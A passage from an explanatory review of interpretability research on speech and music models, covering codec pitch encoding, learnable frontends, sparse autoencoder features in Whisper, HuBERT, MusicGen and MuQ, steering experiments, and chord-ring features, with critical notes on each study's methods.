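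Speech codecs also seem to preserve pitch, but in a form that is hard to see in individual tokens. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, plotted the learned vectors for the tokens of two codecs, SpeechTokenizer and BigCodec, and coloured them by the pitch of the speech they came from. Apart from one small cluster of high voices, the vectors were not visibly organised by pitch. They then trained a transformer to predict pitch from the token sequences. Its average errors were 6.48 for SpeechTokenizer and 7.04 for BigCodec, not much worse than the 4.60 for a similar model that used a mel spectrogram. The transformer could combine many tokens, whereas each point in the plots represented only one.

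If the strides caused serious losses, codecs should struggle most with sounds made of a few steady tones, and DAC does struggle with the glockenspiel. Biswas and Villemoes trained an enhanced version, DACe, on additional tonal recordings and on artificial tones that made up a third of each training batch. At the same bitrate, listeners consistently preferred DACe, with large gains for the glockenspiel and triangle, even though DACe runs at 48 kHz, where Cosme-Clifford's rule predicts more collisions than at DAC's 44.1 kHz. So training data seems to matter a great deal for tonal sounds. The gains may be larger than on typical music, because Biswas and Villemoes chose excerpts on which the two codecs differed most.

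Aliasing can still degrade the sound a model generates. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) reduces aliasing by changing the activation functions and upsampling layers that turn a compact representation back into sound. Its models outperformed existing systems on singing, music and general audio, and performed about equally well on speech. The paper studies the decoder, where aliasing adds false tones to the output, so it does not show what an encoder retains.

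### Encoders with frequency built in

A spectrogram avoids most of these collisions by separating the frequencies first, while the waveform still has all its samples, and then measuring the energy in each band. That energy usually changes much more slowly than the wave, so 100 values a second can describe it reasonably well.

LEAF, the Learnable Audio Frontend (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021), follows a similar sequence with adjustable parts. It passes the waveform through 40 filters, each of which lets through one band of frequencies. It then squares the outputs to obtain energy and smooths each channel with its own low-pass filter before reducing the number of values. Each band filter has two adjustable numbers, its centre frequency and its width, whereas an ordinary convolutional filter of the same length would have 401. Each channel therefore represents one band, whatever values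 are learned. SincNet, an earlier design, also uses band filters but reduces the number of values by keeping the largest in each short stretch, without smoothing first.

These designs lose little accuracy by having orderly channels. In *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022), LEAF matched mel spectrograms at labelling everyday sounds when training was supervised. With self-supervised training, it raised linear-probe accuracy by 14 percentage points.

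However, LEAF's frequency scale comes mostly from the filter arrangement people chose before training. Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, started the filters in four different arrangements, trained them to detect speech or identify birds, and measured how far they moved on a scale from 0 to 1. For speech detection, filters that started on the mel scale moved by 0.13 on average, and evenly spaced ones by 0.07. Filters moved further for birdsong, but generally stayed close to their starting arrangement. Evenly spaced filters performed best on both tasks, so the mel scale was not ideal, even though filters that started on it stayed close to it.

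Some codecs now build frequency into their design too. *Soft Disentanglement in Frequency Bands for Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) presents a codec that splits the waveform into frequency bands to help separate its features. Cosme-Clifford's results don't show how much such designs would help, because the tests did not include LEAF, SincNet or a codec of this kind.

Frequency bands are also not the same as pitch or timbre. A channel for the band around 400 Hz responds to the fundamental of a 400 Hz note, the second harmonic of a 200 Hz note and the fourth of a 100 Hz note. Later layers still have to group the harmonics that belong together, and the result need not have a dedicated neuron. Cosme-Clifford counts RAVE, a model for real-time music synthesis, among the designs with frequency structure. Yet when McCallum and Grierson played natural recordings to three RAVE models, 58.7% of the decoder's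 neurons correlated with both pitch and tempo more strongly than chance would predict. The threshold was a low correlation, roughly 0.09, and some of the overlap could come from recordings in which pitch and tempo vary together.

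## What do sparse autoencoders find in speech models?

In speech models, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have found features for particular speech sounds, laughter, whispered speech, and the start and end of speech. Adjusting some features changes a model's output as expected. However, in the most detailed study, many features changed when the researchers repeated the training from a different random state, and erasing one vowel required between 160 and 1,152 features, depending on the test.

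### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. As with a probe, they first freeze the speech model and save its activations at one layer, but an SAE needs no labels. Its encoder turns each activation vector x into a list of numbers f, usually much longer than x, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

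x′ = Df + b

E and D are tables of weights, and c and b are lists of constants. ReLU makes every entry in f zero or positive. Each column of D is a direction in the speech model's activation space, and these directions are the SAE's features. The decoder adds them together in the amounts given by f. The number of features divided by the size of x is the expansion factor, so an SAE with 6,144 features for a layer of 768 numbers has an expansion factor of 8. If the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, f must be longer than x to give each feature its own entry.

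In the simplest version, training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the feature activations and is weighted by λ. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, explains why both are necessary. The SAE could produce sparse codes that have little to do with the original activations if it were trained without the reconstruction error, and it could use many small values for every input if it were trained without the penalty.

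### Why sparsity can settle the choice of directions

The reconstruction error alone can't identify a basis, because a rotated set of directions can rebuild the same vectors equally well. The penalty breaks the tie. Take the earlier layer with two numbers, in which pitch and loudness lie at 45 degrees to the coordinates, and compare two possible dictionaries. One uses the layer's own coordinates as its directions, and the other uses the pitch and loudness directions. Both rebuild every sound perfectly, but their penalties differ:

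| Sound | Layer's numbers | Penalty with the layer's coordinates | Penalty with pitch and loudness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch 3, loudness 0 | (2.12, 2.12) | 4.24 | 3 |
| Pitch 3, loudness 3 | (4.24, 0) | 4.24 | 6 |

For the first sound, the pitch and loudness directions give a sparser description because only one of them is active. For the second, they give a less sparse description because a single coordinate of the layer already describes the sound. The better dictionary therefore depends on how often the two properties occur together. If they always occurred together at equal strength, the SAE would learn only the mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues more generally that no label-free reconstruction method can reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless it makes further assumptions.

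An SAE with room for a third direction can do better than either two-direction dictionary by keeping one feature for pitch, one for loudness and one for sounds that are both high-pitched and loud. A large dictionary may contain many such combinations, so the number of features an SAE finds is not a count of the network's basic properties.

### L1 penalties and top-k

The L1 penalty also makes feature values too small. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 should have the value a, the loss is smallest when the SAE gives it the value a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.2, a true value of 3 becomes 2.9, and a true value of 0.08 becomes zero. Peng, Chen and Hain (2026), in *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, describe this shrinkage as a reason to use a top-k SAE instead. It keeps the k largest activations for each frame and sets the rest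 to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty.

A top-k SAE uses k features for every frame, whether the frame contains silence or the noise of a crowded room. Batch top-k instead keeps the k × n largest activations across a batch of n frames, so complex frames can use more features than simple ones.

Both methods can leave "dead" features, which never activate. A common remedy adds a second loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. Sadov used it in a top-k SAE for Whisper and still found many dead features. In Sadov's experiments, L1 SAEs tended to reconstruct activations more accurately than top-k SAEs, but training them on everyday sounds always failed, while top-k training succeeded. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), poor settings can also make features collapse, duplicate one another or absorb one another. Absorption leaves gaps in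 an otherwise clear feature, because another feature takes over some of its cases.

### The first experiments on Whisper

In 2023, Reid trained SAEs on the residual stream of the smallest Whisper model. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* gives examples of features for "r", "n", "p" and "l", and one for "an", "in" and "on". These sounds are much like those Reid found for single neurons in the feed-forward layers.

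Sadov repeated the experiment with an L1 SAE that had 200 features for a layer of 384 numbers, which Sadov thought was probably too few. The features tended to respond to groups of similar sounds, such as "ch" and "sh". One responded to boundaries between words, even without a silence. Turning down a feature for "th" removed "th" from several places in a transcript. In the largest Whisper model, Sadov found a feature for pauses where a comma would belong, and multiplying it by 100 filled a transcript with commas. These are single demonstrations on one recording, but they show that the features can affect the output.

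Whisper also has features for sounds that do not need transcribing. Sadov trained an SAE on AudioSet and examined its features using labelled everyday sounds. Some had a clear label, such as laughter or keyboard clacking. Others grouped sounds from different sources, such as sirens with the cries of animals and infants, or bells with buzzing and honking.

Another early project failed to separate male from female speakers in the smallest Whisper model. Its SAE had three times as many features as the layer has dimensions. A classifier that used the features with the largest differences between the groups recognised essentially none of the female speakers. The layer may still have contained the information, because the SAE was barely sparse, with about half of its features active at once. Aparin and colleagues later found that, in HuBERT and a larger Whisper model, about 10 to 150 features captured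 most of the information needed for two-way distinctions such as gender.

### Laughter, whispered speech and the edges of speech

Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. They used about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 features and used batch top-k with k = 50, so an average frame activated fewer than 1% of them. They also tried EnCodec but left it out because its SAE was not sparse enough.

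To find features for labelled sounds, the researchers tested how well each feature separated clips with a given label from all the others. They counted a label as found if a feature reached an F1 score above 0.5 at some threshold. Laughter met this criterion in layers 1 to 6 of HuBERT and in three layers of Whisper, and sighs and sneezes met it in both models. The best feature for whispered speech, in HuBERT's fourth layer, had an F1 score of 0.6. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 40% of the whispered clips, and 40% of its detections would be wrong. Because the search tried thousands of features at many thresholds, the best scores may be partly luck.

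No feature reliably identified breathing or animal sounds. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models spread these concepts over several features. For animals, the problem may be the category itself, since a bark sounds little like birdsong. A separate analysis of the same SAEs found a feature for "birds chirping", and Sadov found one for the calls of birds and insects. Features seem to match human categories best when the members of a category sound alike, which is consistent with M2D using some of the same neurons for coughs and barks.

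Two features in HuBERT's eleventh layer mark the beginning and end of speech. The team found them by averaging the spectrograms around each feature's active frames. Most of the sound energy came after the centre of the averaged spectrogram for the start feature, and before it for the end feature. Sadov had found similar features in the largest Whisper model, including one for speech that starts after a silence. Such boundaries are clearly useful for transcribing speech or predicting hidden parts of it, but a listener asked to describe a sound might not mention them.

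Written labels for features were often too vague. The team's captioning model, given the joined frames for each feature, produced some useful descriptions, such as "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing". But its caption for a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" was "a man is speaking". The model was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds, so its captions lacked phonetic detail.

### Speech sounds

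Aparin and colleagues tested more directly whether features correspond to speech sounds by aligning recordings with their phonemes. They labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the feature's active frames. In the last layer, features identified the correct phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT.

These scores are easier to achieve than they sound, because a frame counted as correct if any active feature had the right label, even if others had wrong ones. If 50 features were active in a frame and each had a label chosen at random from 40 phonemes, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − (39/40)⁵⁰, or about 72%. The real labels are far from random, and many features may have no label, so this is not an estimate of the true baseline. But a score based on one answer per frame would be much more informative.

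Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, looked at how selective individual features are. Parra trained an L1 SAE with 4,096 features on the last layer of a larger HuBERT model, with a target of about 3% active at once. For the features whose activation varied most, Parra averaged each one's activation within broad classes of speech sound. Four of these features favoured affricates, such as the "ch" in "church", and three others were active for every class. Parra concludes that the features are only partly monosemantic.

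The features that vary most are not a representative sample, because a feature that responds to a rare sound is zero most of the time and so tends to vary little. The broad classes could also hide selectivity within a class, since a feature active for only one vowel and a feature active for all vowels would both count as vowel features. Parra's result is still a useful warning that sparse features can be as mixed as neurons.

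### Do the same features appear again?

Aparin and colleagues tested whether a second SAE, trained from a different random state, finds the same features. To compare a feature from one SAE with a feature from the other, they divided the number of frames in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. They counted the two as a match if the result was above 0.5.

Aparin and colleagues state in their abstract that over 50% of features remain consistent across random seeds, which set the starting state. Their detailed results show that the proportion depends on the layer and the type of sound. The table gives the number of matching features out of 6,144.

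| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two seeds, speech | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
| HuBERT, two seeds, music | 363 (6%) | 1,517 (25%) | 2,537 (41%) | 3,390 (55%) | 2,267 (37%) |
| HuBERT, two seeds, sound effects | 447 (7%) | 1,395 (23%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,725 (44%) | 1,826 (30%) |
| HuBERT and Whisper, speech | 50 (1%) | 95 (2%) | 65 (1%) | 125 (2%) | 180 (3%) |

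Only layers 10 and 12 pass 50% on speech, only layer 10 does on music, and no layer does on sound effects. The comparison between seeds covers only HuBERT, so it provides no evidence about Whisper.

Dead features can never match, so they may explain part of the low figure for layer 1. The paper reports that the number of live features was always at least 1,536, twice the size of the layer. If layer 1 had only that many, its 419 matches would be 27% of them, still far below half.

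Another comparison suggests that the random starting state affects which features an SAE learns. The layer 1 SAE had 1,532 features that matched its own features from halfway through training, and 419 that matched those of an SAE trained from a different seed. Many features had therefore settled by the halfway point, but they varied with the seed. SAEs in other fields have shown similar instability.

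HuBERT and Whisper share very few features by this measure, which Aparin and colleagues attribute to the models' different training data and tasks. But the measure is also sensitive to timing. Suppose a speech sound lasts five frames and each model has a feature for it, but one feature starts and stops two frames later than the other. Both features are active in three frames and at least one is active in seven, so the score is 0.43, which is too low to count as a match. The two models could therefore have features for many of the same sounds even though few of their features match. Comparing the features after allowing for small delays would help to test this.

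### Erasing the letter "A"

If a vowel had its own feature, removing that feature should make the vowel unrecognisable without affecting other vowels. Aparin and colleagues tested this with recordings of five people pronouncing letters of the alphabet. They ranked HuBERT's SAE features by how well each separated the letter "A" from the other vowels, then removed them in that order, training a new classifier after each removal.

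The team had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, to erase "A" almost completely. The classifier still recognised the other vowels well until the team had removed over 27%. The features separate the vowels to some degree, since "A" disappears first. In work on text models that the paper cites, removing tens of features was enough to erase concepts such as gender or occupation.

The number of features that must be removed to erase a vowel depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, it was only 160 to 400. The team has more trust in the larger number, which came from the classifier without a penalty, because a penalty can stop a classifier from using information that is still there. But they warn that the classifier without a penalty was unstable, because it had more features than training recordings. Testing with many more speakers would make consistent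 results from both classifiers more likely.

Recognising a vowel is much easier than erasing it, because erasing it means removing every feature that carries it. One or two of the best SAE features were enough to distinguish a vowel from the others with high accuracy, but one or two coordinates of HuBERT's raw activations did equally well. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the SAE makes a vowel easier to find, although with the penalty, erasing a vowel took fewer SAE features than raw coordinates.

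### How sparse should speech features be?

Researchers must choose how many features may be active at once, and the best number seems to differ between properties of speech. Peng and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on activations from WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, then trained systems for several tasks on the sparse features. The table shows their results for WavLM with 4,608 features.

| Active features per frame | Phoneme error rate | Speakers identified correctly |
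|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.50% | 58.1% |
| 64 | 5.19% | 55.4% |
| 128 | 4.77% | 53.9% |
| 256 | 4.67% | 53.3% |

Phoneme recognition improves with more active features, up to 128, while speaker identification works best with the fewest. If each phoneme had its own feature, 32 active features should be plenty. The further improvement suggests that the SAE spreads phonetic detail over many features, or needs them to represent how a sound varies with its neighbours. Aparin and colleagues used k = 50, so their SAEs may have lost some phonetic detail that less sparse ones would have kept.

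*LISE* (2026) argues that large sparse dictionaries are a poor fit for speaker embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a voice. Voices differ by degrees, and listeners can describe only a limited number of their qualities. Splitting one quality among many features that are either active or inactive could hide the scale that listeners hear. *LISE* instead breaks a voice into 5 to 50 components that are all available at once, with weights that change gradually. The speaker results from Peng and colleagues don't contradict this argument, because features can help a classifier identify people without corresponding to qualities a listener could describe.

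A text-to-speech model lets researchers compare speech and text within one network. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied CosyVoice3, in which a language model reads text and produces 25 speech tokens per second. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features, 50 active for each token, on the combined sequence of text and speech tokens. In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed speech and text about equally well. At layer 20, the share of variance they explained was 0.08 lower for speech than for text.

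This fits the hypothesis that audio activations are denser than text activations, but only for some layers. The difference could also come from the speech tokens themselves, which Koriagin and colleagues note are drawn from a larger and less predictable vocabulary. Varying k separately for speech and text would show how many more features speech needs for the same accuracy.

### A comparison with brain activity

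Aparin and colleagues also tested whether SAE features predict the brain's response to speech. They used EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp from 19 people listening to audiobooks. For each of 1,000 features from each speech model, they fitted a linear model that predicts the signal at one electrode from the feature's activation at various delays.

After correcting for the number of tests, about 1.5% of the HuBERT features and 1% of the Whisper features had a significant relationship with the signal. Many of these responded to particular vowels. The correction makes it unlikely that all of them are due to chance, but the result covers few features and only one electrode. A feature that rises whenever speech gets louder might also correlate with the signal, whatever speech sound it represents. Testing the recording's loudness and HuBERT's raw coordinates in the same way would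 show whether the SAE features add anything beyond these.

### Stopping Whisper from transcribing noise

Aparin and colleagues also adjusted SAE features to reduce Whisper's false transcriptions of noise and music. They trained a classifier to predict, from the features, which non-speech clips Whisper would treat as speech. They then shifted each of the 100 features with the largest weights in the direction that made a false detection less likely.

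Across three collections of noise and other sounds, the average rate of false detections fell from 37% to 11%. The word error rate on clear speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the steering almost eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

Part of the improvement came from replacing Whisper's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, without any steering. This step alone reduced false detections in one collection of background noise from 51% to 36%. Averaged over all three collections, it accounts for about a quarter of the total reduction. The SAE may discard something that contributes to false detections, but the team did not find out what.

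A follow-up study, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), tested steering on about 27,000 clips that were not used to choose the features. It counted a false transcription whenever a clip passed Whisper's filter for non-speech, which uses both the model's estimate of how likely it is that speech is absent and its confidence in the transcript. This definition gives much higher rates than the first study's, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

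The table compares steering with SAE features and steering with raw activations. The raw method adds the average difference in activations between clips that caused false transcriptions and clips that did not. The English figures are word errors on clear recordings, and the Chinese figures are character errors on one large collection.

| Model and method | False transcriptions | English errors | Chinese errors |
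|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small, unsteered | 72.6% | 3.50% | 27.0% |
| Raw activations, last layer | 65.6% | 3.53% | 33.0% |
| SAE features, last layer | 14.1% | 4.45% | 93.0% |
| Whisper-large-v3, unsteered | 86.9% | 2.11% | 10.5% |
| Raw activations, last layer | 82.4% | 4.11% | 14.2% |
| SAE features, last layer | 29.0% | 2.38% | 39.3% |
| SAE features, two layers | 27.3% | 3.70% | 66.2% |

SAE steering reduced false transcriptions far more, while adjusting only 25 features in the small model and 10 in each steered layer of the large one. Steering raw activations at three layers of the small model narrowed the gap, but the false transcription rate was still 40.6%. Another method, Calm-Whisper, retrains a few parts of the large model's decoder. On a collection of city sounds, it lowered the rate from 96.0% to 15.5%, compared with 19.9% for SAE steering at two layers. It also harmed English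 transcription less than SAE steering did.

Even without steering, passing activations through the SAEs considerably raised the error rates on Chinese speech. Aparin and colleagues think this is because the SAEs' training data included no Chinese speech. An SAE will probably provide good directions only for the kinds of sound in its training data, even if the speech model handles many more.

Classifiers predicted false transcriptions about as well from raw activations as from SAE features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores were 0.76 and 0.74 for the small model, and 0.77 and 0.80 for the large model. The advantage in steering therefore did not come from clearer information about false transcriptions. The SAE seems to offer a more effective way to change the activations. Choosing the features did not require naming them, so the experiment does not show that they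 match anything a listener would recognise.

### Steering a synthetic voice

CosyVoice3 provides a better test of named features because changing them can change the sound it produces. Koriagin and colleagues selected three features from layer 20 that had been automatically labelled as laughter, cues to the speaker's gender, and speech rate. They adjusted each one while the model read 10 texts in 40 voices, and measured the results with automatic tools.

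Strengthening the laughter feature raised the average estimated probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Adjusting the gender feature moved the estimated probability of a male voice from 0.63 to 0.94 in one direction and to 0.06 in the other. Adjusting the speech-rate feature lengthened the average voiced duration from 4.0 seconds to 10.6, or shortened it to 2.8, and the words reportedly stayed the same.

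These three were chosen from many candidates, so they don't represent the whole dictionary. For a broader sample, the researchers checked whether a feature's label could distinguish clips that activate it from clips that don't. Labels for speech features scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5, compared with 0.92 for text features. The same language model wrote and tested the labels, which could inflate both scores. The steering results are stronger evidence because separate tools measured the sound. But a classifier may mislabel a strongly altered voice that doesn't sound natural, so listeners would have to judge whether the added laughter sounds like laughter.

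## What do sparse autoencoders find in music models and audio codecs?

In music models, sparse autoencoders have found features for instruments and styles, and rings of twelve features that together represent the major or minor chords. Some features respond to clips that share a sound with no established name, but it is hard to show that these features reflect more than chance patterns in the data. Sparse autoencoders work better on some codecs than on others, but no codec is best for every property, and the size of a codec's latents affects the comparison.

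### Features in MusicGen

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, trained SAEs on the large and small versions of MusicGen. They ran about 160,000 clips through the models, most around ten seconds long, and saved residual stream activations from five layers of each model. They used no text prompts because they wanted to see how the models organise music without words.

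Each SAE had 4 or 32 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and kept the 32 or 100 largest activations in each frame. The largest SAE had 65,536 features. Most features rarely activated, so the researchers discarded any active in under 1% of the test clips. They also discarded any active in over 25%, which they considered too general to interpret. The table shows how many features remained for the large model.

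| Expansion factor | Active per frame | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 24 | Layer 36 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 32 | 32 | 30 | 117 | 149 | 135 | 71 |
| 4 | 100 | 407 | 109 | 147 | 28 | 25 |
| 32 | 100 | 2,344 | 222 | 412 | 131 | 177 |

About half of all the remaining features came from one SAE. The large model had 4,527 of these features, while the small model had 170 across its 20 SAEs and no more than 59 in any setting.

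These counts depend heavily on the filter. A feature counted as active in a clip even if it was active in only one of about 500 frames, so a feature for a common note or chord could easily exceed the 25% limit and be removed. A later study suggests that the filter discards useful features. Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, reused an SAE with 4,096 features from layer 12 of the small model. In the original counts, no SAE of that size at that layer had any features left after filtering. Yet a small network trained on the reused SAE's features predicted experts' ratings of computer-generated music with a correlation of 0.79.

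### Labels from ten clips

Singh and colleagues represented each feature by the ten clips on which its average activation was highest. Listening to the clips for just 1% of the features in the largest dictionary would take about 18 hours, so they automated the labelling. They played the ten clips in a row to Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to generate candidate names and descriptions. Separately, they used Essentia, a set of existing music classifiers, to suggest tags for genre, mood and instruments. They then used CLAP to score how well each label matched the clips.

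Eighty people checked the labels, 40 for each method. For each of ten features, a participant heard three clips, chose the label that best described what the clips had in common, and rated their confidence in it out of 5. Average confidence was 3.96 for the Essentia tags and 3.19 for Gemini's labels. So people found many of the labels plausible, especially the simpler ones. The check did not include other clips that fit a label, so it doesn't show whether the label predicts when the feature will activate.

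In the large model, features from later layers matched their labels better on average, as measured by CLAP. Layer 2 had by far the most features, but they seem harder to name.

### Familiar sounds and patterns without a name

Singh and colleagues report some features that match established categories, such as taiko drums, hardstyle techno, Baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. The harpsichord feature also responds to Baroque string music, so it may track a style as much as an instrument.

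Other features group sounds that musicians have no standard term for. One responds to electronic beeps and glitches, and another to a single sustained note on any solo instrument. A third responds to bell-like sounds that waver. A fourth responds to computer-sequenced piano in romantic pop, with rigid timing and little variation in loudness. A short phrase is enough to describe each of these sounds, so the lack of a standard term is more a gap in musical vocabulary than a sign that people can't put the sound into words.

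Listeners can often find something in common between ten clips, even when a feature has no consistent meaning. The researchers' best evidence that this doesn't explain their results is that different SAEs sometimes find the same feature, judged by how many of the top ten clips match. Three SAEs at layer 36 of the large model each had a feature for distorted rock, and two at layer 2 had one for string orchestra. But these are familiar categories, and the paper reports no such match for the four unnamed examples. A match also shows only that the pattern is stable, which could be equally true of a flaw shared by many recordings. Singh and colleagues propose treating the features as hypotheses about musical structure for later research to confirm or reject, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

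Automatic labels can describe noise as music. Li and colleagues ranked features by how closely each one's contribution to the predicted rating followed the experts' ratings. Gemini and a professional music producer then described the two-second extracts that activated the features most. The producer saw neither the ranking nor Gemini's captions. The table gives some of their descriptions.

| Correlation with ratings | Gemini | Producer |
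|---|---|---|
| +0.54 | classical, string | string classical |
| +0.49 | folk, upbeat | folk guitar texture |
| −0.48 | pop, upbeat | bad vocal and noisy percussion |
| −0.60 | rock, energetic | big noise, random trumpet |
| −0.61 | classical, calm | random high-frequency noise |

Gemini and the producer mostly agreed about features linked to high ratings. For features linked to low ratings, Gemini named a genre where the producer heard a defect. A feature that responds to high-frequency noise may well be consistent and useful, but anyone who relied on Gemini's caption would think it responds to calm classical music. Only one producer took part, so the comparison is worth repeating with more listeners.

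### Steering MusicGen

To test whether features influence the music, Singh and colleagues added one feature's direction at a time to the residual stream while the large model responded to the prompt "Simple melody". They counted an improvement if steering brought the music closer to the feature's top ten clips, as measured by CLAP. Steering produced an improvement for 268 of 1,071 features overall, and for 15% to 35% depending on the SAE. This rate is hard to interpret because some arbitrary changes to the music would also bring it closer to the clips.

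In a listening test, ten people each heard ten sets of three clips: one unsteered, one steered with a feature, and one steered equally strongly in a random direction, which was the missing control. For each set, they chose the clip that best matched another clip typical of the feature. They picked the clip steered with the feature 66 times out of 100 and each of the others 17 times. The features came from the 50 that had responded best to steering, so the test shows that some features control qualities people can hear, but not how many do.

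### Chords as rings of twelve features

Musicians often define a concept by how it relates to others. A major chord can be built on any of twelve notes, so "major chord" covers a family of twelve, each one semitone (the smallest step on a piano) above the last. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, by Lin and Xia, looks for such families in two music models, MuQ and MusicFM. The method has four steps:

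1. Make copies of 326 synthesised songs with the pitch moved up or down by one or two semitones, then take three neighbouring versions of each extract, each a semitone above the last.
2. Run all three versions through the music model and train a separate SAE on each version's activations.
3. Make the three SAEs use the same feature numbers at every moment. The method picks the numbers with the highest activation in any of the three, after putting the activations on a common scale.
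4. Compare the directions that the SAEs have learned, and link each feature to its counterpart one semitone higher.

Suppose that feature 17 in the middle SAE responds to C major chords. Whenever the middle version has a C major chord, the higher version has a C sharp major chord, and its SAE also uses feature 17. Feature 17 in the higher SAE therefore tends to learn the music model's direction for C sharp major. Lin and Xia search the middle SAE for the feature with the most similar direction. If this is feature 203, it should respond to C sharp major, so they link 17 to 203. Repeating the process links 203 to a feature for D major, and so on. The lower version provides a second comparison for each link, and the method drops links whose directions are not similar enough.

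A feature for something that doesn't depend on pitch, such as a rhythm, should link to itself. Some other features form open chains, including a long one that roughly follows the melody. Chord features can form a closed ring, because raising a chord by an octave, or twelve semitones, gives a chord with the same name. Lin and Xia found a ring of twelve for major chords and another for minor chords in both models. After identifying a few features in a ring from examples, they could name the rest from their order.

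The method supplies the semitone steps, but it doesn't require the rings to close. Lin and Xia never transposed a song by more than two semitones, so no training example linked a chord to the same chord an octave away. The closed rings are therefore evidence that the music models themselves represent chords an octave apart similarly.

### A ring for the fourth note of the scale

MuQ also has a ring of features that nobody had labelled in advance. Each feature responds to a combination of chord and key, where the chord is built on the fourth note of the key's scale. In C major that note is F, so chords built on F activate the ring's F feature, while other chords activate nothing in the ring. In B flat major the fourth note is E flat, and chords built on E flat activate the E flat feature.

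In a minor key, the ring tends to follow the relative major, the major key that uses the same notes. For example, A minor shares its notes with C major, so in A minor the ring should respond to chords on F, the fourth note of C major, and not to chords on D, the fourth note of A minor.

Earlier studies often averaged the frames of a clip before training a probe to predict its key, which hides a signal that appears only during certain chords. Lin and Xia tested MuQ on simple rising scales, from which a person could easily tell the key, and found no evidence that the model recognised the key before the relevant chord appeared.

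### Testing the rings against linear probes

Lin and Xia used the chord rings to recognise chords by choosing the feature with the highest average activation during each chord. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on labelled frames from the same 326 songs. Both methods in the table were given the times at which the chords change. The scores are the percentage of chord time for which a method correctly identified both the root note and whether the chord was major or minor.

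| Recordings | MuQ rings | MuQ probe | MusicFM rings | MusicFM probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pop | 79.0% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 80.1% |
| Japanese pop | 83.8% | 84.7% | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| Synthesised songs | 82.1% | 86.4% | 80.1% | 85.7% |

The rings score nearly as well as the probe, especially in MuQ, and needed far fewer labels. When the method also had to find the chord changes, using another SAE feature, MuQ's rings scored 74% to 77%. The procedure also relied on labels indirectly, because it used a trained chord probe to help choose which stage of SAE training to keep.

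The next table gives the accuracy of key detection from MuQ. The ring for the fourth note and its matching probe have 12 possible answers, because they treat a minor key and its relative major as the same. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple rule, based on music theory, that infers the key from the two chord rings. This rule has 24 possible answers, because it also distinguishes major from minor.

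| Recordings | Fourth-note ring | Fourth-note probe | Rule using chord rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many genres (FMAKv2) | 56.9% | 54.7% | 64.1% |
| Nine genres (GTZAN) | 51.6% | 48.8% | 58.7% |
| Electronic dance music (GiantSteps) | 50.5% | 47.7% | 62.4% |

The ring does slightly better than the probe, but the probe learned to detect the same fourth-note chords rather than the key. A probe trained directly on key might do better than either. The rule has a harder task than the ring but is more accurate, so the chord rings contain information about key that the fourth-note ring doesn't capture.

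Linear probes could also detect chords on the first and fifth notes of the key, though less accurately. The SAEs had no clear features for them. Lin and Xia suggest that MuQ doesn't represent this information separately and that the probes combine it from other features, such as those for chords. But MuQ might represent it separately as a weak signal that an SAE with only 48 active features per frame leaves out.

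### Where the rings fail

MusicFM had no ring for the fourth note. When Lin and Xia instead searched a standard SAE for the features most similar to the probe's directions, key accuracy in MusicFM was 26% to 35%, compared with 41% to 51% for the probe. Even in MuQ, layer 6 had no ring for minor chords at any threshold they tried.

Training from different random states doesn't always produce closed rings under the strict method, which allows each feature only one link in and one link out. Lin and Xia still identified the three main structures in every repetition when they allowed up to ten links each way, and used this looser method in their tests of chord and key detection. Allowing more links also makes it easier to find a ring by chance, so a count of rings in shuffled features would be a useful control.

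Activations for real songs are less tidy than in the clearest examples. In one C minor song, they were broad and overlapped between neighbouring chords, and some expected responses were weak or missing. Key detection was least accurate for blues, and activations for blues and hip-hop were harder to interpret than for other genres. The method also assumes that music moves in semitones. Lin and Xia acknowledge that this assumption and their choice of songs lead mostly to Western concepts. Finding structure in music that uses other scales might require different pitch steps.

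### Finding the features for a word

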